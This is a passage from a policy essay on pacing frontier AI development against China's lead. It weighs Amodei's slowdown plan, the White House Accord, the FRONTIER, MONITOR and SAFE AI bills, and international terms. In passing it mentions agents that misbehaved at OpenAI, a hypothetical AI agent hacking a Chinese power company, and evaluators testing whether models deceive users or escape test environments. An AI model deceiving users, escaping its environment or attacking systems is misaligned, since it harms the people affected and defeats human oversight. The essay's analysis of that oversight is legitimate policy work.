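A government could safely slow down for only three months, because the estimated lead is six months, with a margin of three months either way. Slowing down for all six would carry an even chance of falling behind. If that margin were a standard deviation instead of a firm limit, a four-month slowdown would carry a 25% chance of falling behind.

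Whether a 17% chance of a short Chinese lead is too high depends on how likely that lead is to become permanent. On the scale used earlier, an American win that leads to a good society is worth 1, a rival's win 0.3 and a disaster 0. Suppose that without the slowdown there is a 20% chance of disaster, and America otherwise wins. If falling behind by even a few weeks meant losing for good, the slowdown would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of disaster to about 9%. If only one in ten such cases led to a lasting defeat, cutting it to 19% would be enough. The case for slowing down therefore depends largely on whether Brose is right that a lost lead is gone for good.

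The example probably overstates the loss, because Chinese companies learn from American models. If half of any American delay carried over to them, a four-month slowdown would shorten the lead by two months, and America would stay at least a month ahead even in the worst case. The example also leaves out theft. Parrack points out that a slower pace gives companies time to improve their security. Four months of that work might protect more of the lead than the slowdown would lose.

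Parrack also thinks rushing saves less time than it seems to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and the company has had to notify more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. If a steadier pace prevented such setbacks, it might lose no time overall.

But his main argument is about compute. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast once both have equally capable AI. At that speed, an American company that fell a month behind would catch up in just over a month. America could also run about nine times as many AI workers as China, in offices or the armed forces, even if their models were equally good.

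Counting on catching up so easily would be unwise. If American laboratories already did research almost twice as fast, their lead should be growing, but by the British measurements it has shrunk since early 2025. Copying by Chinese companies probably explains much of the difference. Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI does more of the research, and he may be right, but America's advantage in compute depends on export controls that leak. Hashim and colleagues report that in December Jensen Huang told Congress he hadn't known about Nvidia chips going to China through a company called Megaspeed.

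A government could also slow down one month at a time instead of committing to four months in advance. After each month, it could have the same evaluators measure the gap again before deciding about the next. The gap would still be uncertain, since Chinese companies might hide their best models, but a mistake would be smaller.

### Too slow, or in the wrong hands

Critics object to pacing for opposite reasons. Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, describes two ways to win: making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, or reaching superintelligence first. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. Inspecting models before release and relying on owners to withdraw dangerous ones don't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. China already leads in these models. People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months,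 and Leavy expects China to gain a lot of influence as poorer countries build on such models.

A law could cover only the most capable models and leave smaller open ones alone. If an open model were dangerous, there would be more reason to test it carefully before release, because nobody could recall it from other people's computers afterward.

Other critics accept the slowdown but don't want companies to manage it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says Amodei is sincere but argues that each of his proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose heavy fines. Evaluators without that power would work beside people who earn several times as much, and many would end up applying for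 jobs at the company they were checking. Karpf compares such evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

A letter to Senate leaders from ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups makes a similar demand. It asks Congress to have the government, and not the companies, set binding safety standards, and to make independent audits mandatory. (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.)

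In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which gave these critics more to criticize. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the draft was much weaker than a bill already before the House and might have made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. In his November essay, Amodei asks for considerably more than the draft did. He wants most federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and complying with them wouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

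If Congress passed what he now proposes, evaluators would have legal backing, which would answer half of Karpf's objection. The other half is about money. Someone other than the company would have to choose the evaluators, pay them well, perhaps from a fee on every frontier developer, and stop them from joining a company they had recently inspected.

### The Accord and its deadlines

On September 29, President Trump and the companies reached a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei sees its recommendations as similar to his first step. On December 3, the White House set deadlines for the Accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force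 sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

The dates are better than a general promise, because in January anyone will be able to see which companies have hired an auditor. But the auditors will start a month before the standards are due, and the companies will choose their own auditors, as Enron chose Arthur Andersen. ARI and its allies wrote two weeks before the signing that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". A company that breaks one can expect bad publicity and an angry White House, but not a fine.

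The Accord barely reduces the lead, since an auditor can work while research goes on. This is a good reason to have it even if Congress does nothing more. It also means the Accord by itself doesn't slow anyone down.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have moved quickly towards stricter rules. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. The bill would require the largest developers to publish information, accept independent audits and report incidents, though its sponsors still wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules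 for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support.

By December 4 it had two rivals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None of the three overrides stronger state laws, and none has passed. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have dangerous models tested and blocked. Hashim and colleagues describe the main differences:

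| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the testing | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a developer must do before release | No binding federal safety standard | Get approval for an advanced model | Meet government safety standards |
| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | No | No | Yes, if the regulator requires them |
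| Republican backing | None formally | None | One House member |

SAFE comes closest to pacing, because it would let the government's AI testing center limit how quickly a company's models improve, or how much compute and other resources go into them, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think the center could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. SAFE would also make developers liable when their models do something unintended that harms outsiders.

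The bill's weakness is that most of its rules would take 18 months to begin. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. That delay is about three times as long as the present American lead. In the meantime, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost immediately, but the government could not regulate how fast a company advanced.

Some of the delay is unavoidable, because the regulator would have to hire people who understand frontier models. Companies also face delays when rules are new, as Baidu did in China. Congress could shorten both delays by starting with a few simple requirements, such as incident reports and access for evaluators, and adding safety standards later.

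These bills are meant to improve safety, but they also shift power from the executives who want to release a model to the official who must approve it. A president could, for instance, pressure the Commerce Secretary to block a model from a company that had refused to help with domestic surveillance. Amodei asks for a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power to block models but expects disputes over how to use it, because nobody can yet measure the risks well. Abuse would be harder if courts could review such orders quickly and the secretary had to explain them to Congress.

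### Terms with China

Any limit on how fast the United States develops AI puts less of its lead at risk if China accepts one too. Trump hosted Xi Jinping on a state visit in September, and the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline came with a new dialogue on AI, in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side. Before the dialogue began, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both governments to discuss their fear of losing control of AI and how to moderate the speed of its development, though it didn't expect a treaty.

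It was right not to expect one. In November, when China hosted the APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent was still describing a dialogue with no promise to slow down.

A hotline can be useful without any such promise. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, a quick call could persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. But a hotline helps only after something has gone wrong, and only if each side chooses to report what happened.

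A joint slowdown would need much more. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, argues that if America wants to limit the pace of frontier AI development, it must work seriously to secure the same restraint from China. In the earlier example, America's six-month lead would stay the same if China matched a four-month slowdown. If China secretly carried on, America would lose four months of that lead. If inspectors detected the cheating within a month and American companies then went back to full speed, the loss would be about one month. So an agreement doesn't need to make cheating impossible, as long as inspectors would detect it quickly.

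It would still be hard to detect. Epoch AI's study of Huawei's site showed that satellites can reveal how much power a large data center can use, but they can't reveal whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the buildings or to records from the chips, and both governments would be reluctant to give a rival either one.

China may also doubt that Washington is sincere in offering restraint while tightening export controls. Amodei regards the controls as insurance in case talks fail, but Beijing could see them as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. Bauschard cites a warning that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before it was too late. Washington could reduce this danger by saying in advance which controls it would relax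 in return for verified limits. Relaxing controls would shrink its lead in compute, so the limits would have to justify that loss.

Other countries have also started to propose terms. On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 chairmanship of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, as Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

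The Toda Peace Institute would go further than the G20. It wants the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks to help set testing standards, and a body with wider legitimacy than any coalition of democracies to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. This body would give a say to many people who can't vote in American or Chinese elections. But the United States and China would both have to accept its decisions, and neither has much reason to yet. Countries are more likely to agree to the Manchester Compact because it is less demanding, but principles alone wouldn't settle how to respond when a country ignored them.

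### Safe for whom, and for what

The differences between these policies are mostly about who does the checking and how much force they have:

| Policy | What it is mainly for | Who checks | What happens on failure | Cost to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with liability | Staying ahead | Courts, after the harm | Victims can sue | Very low, unless an accident stops work |
| Amodei's pacing | Safety without losing the lead | Embedded evaluators, later with legal backing | Government could block a model | Up to the whole lead in models |
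| The Accord | Safety | Auditors the companies hire | Mainly bad publicity | Very low |
| FRONTIER | Safety and disclosure | Independent organisations | Government can block a model | Low |
| MONITOR | Safety | Independent organisations and a licensing office | No release | Depends on how quickly it grants approval |
| SAFE AI | Safety, including limits on speed | Government evaluators | Halting orders and liability | Depends on the limits it sets |
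| US-China dialogue and hotline | Avoiding accidents and escalation | Each government | A phone call | None so far |
| Manchester Compact | Human control and beneficial use | Independent checks, not yet specified | Not yet specified | None until countries agree on limits |

Safety or staying ahead comes first in almost every row. Income hardly comes up, except that liability would compensate people harmed by AI. A worker whose employer replaced her with a safe model would have no claim under any of these policies. The Decoder reports that Anthropic published its plan for job losses at the same time as its framework for regulating frontier models, and said it was ready to put significant money behind it. The two are separate documents, so a company could meet every safety requirement in the framework even if no one had adopted the plan for job losses.

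A bill on dangerous AI models can reasonably leave out taxes and benefits, which can mostly wait, but leaving out ownership is less reasonable. If the bill also had to settle the future of work, it might not pass in time to stop a dangerous model.

Liberty is a more worrying gap because safety tests can miss the problem entirely. Evaluators check whether a model deceives its users or breaks out of its test environment. A model that obediently tracks every protester for the police would pass. A model that helped a president ignore an election would also pass, unless someone had thought to test for that. Making AI more obedient makes it more useful for both purposes, so safety work alone could leave citizens less free.

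The people and offices these policies would create could guard against abuses of power as well as accidents. Evaluators who already have access to a company's training methods could search its models for secret loyalties, and report to Congress if one executive could command the best model alone. A licence could forbid a company from selling tools for mass surveillance at home. The White House showed that it can attach such conditions when it did so for political neutrality. None of this would require slower research, so it would use up very little of the lead.

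Someone also has to decide on the conditions, and no one has been given that job. Amodei lists public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down, because society must have a say in how people use AI. His three steps assign work to evaluators, companies and governments, but they don't assign anyone to run that deliberation. The congressional commission that Bill Drexel proposes on what democratic AI is for could do it. The commission would need to start before the slowdown, because appointing members and hiring staff would take up about all of the four months.
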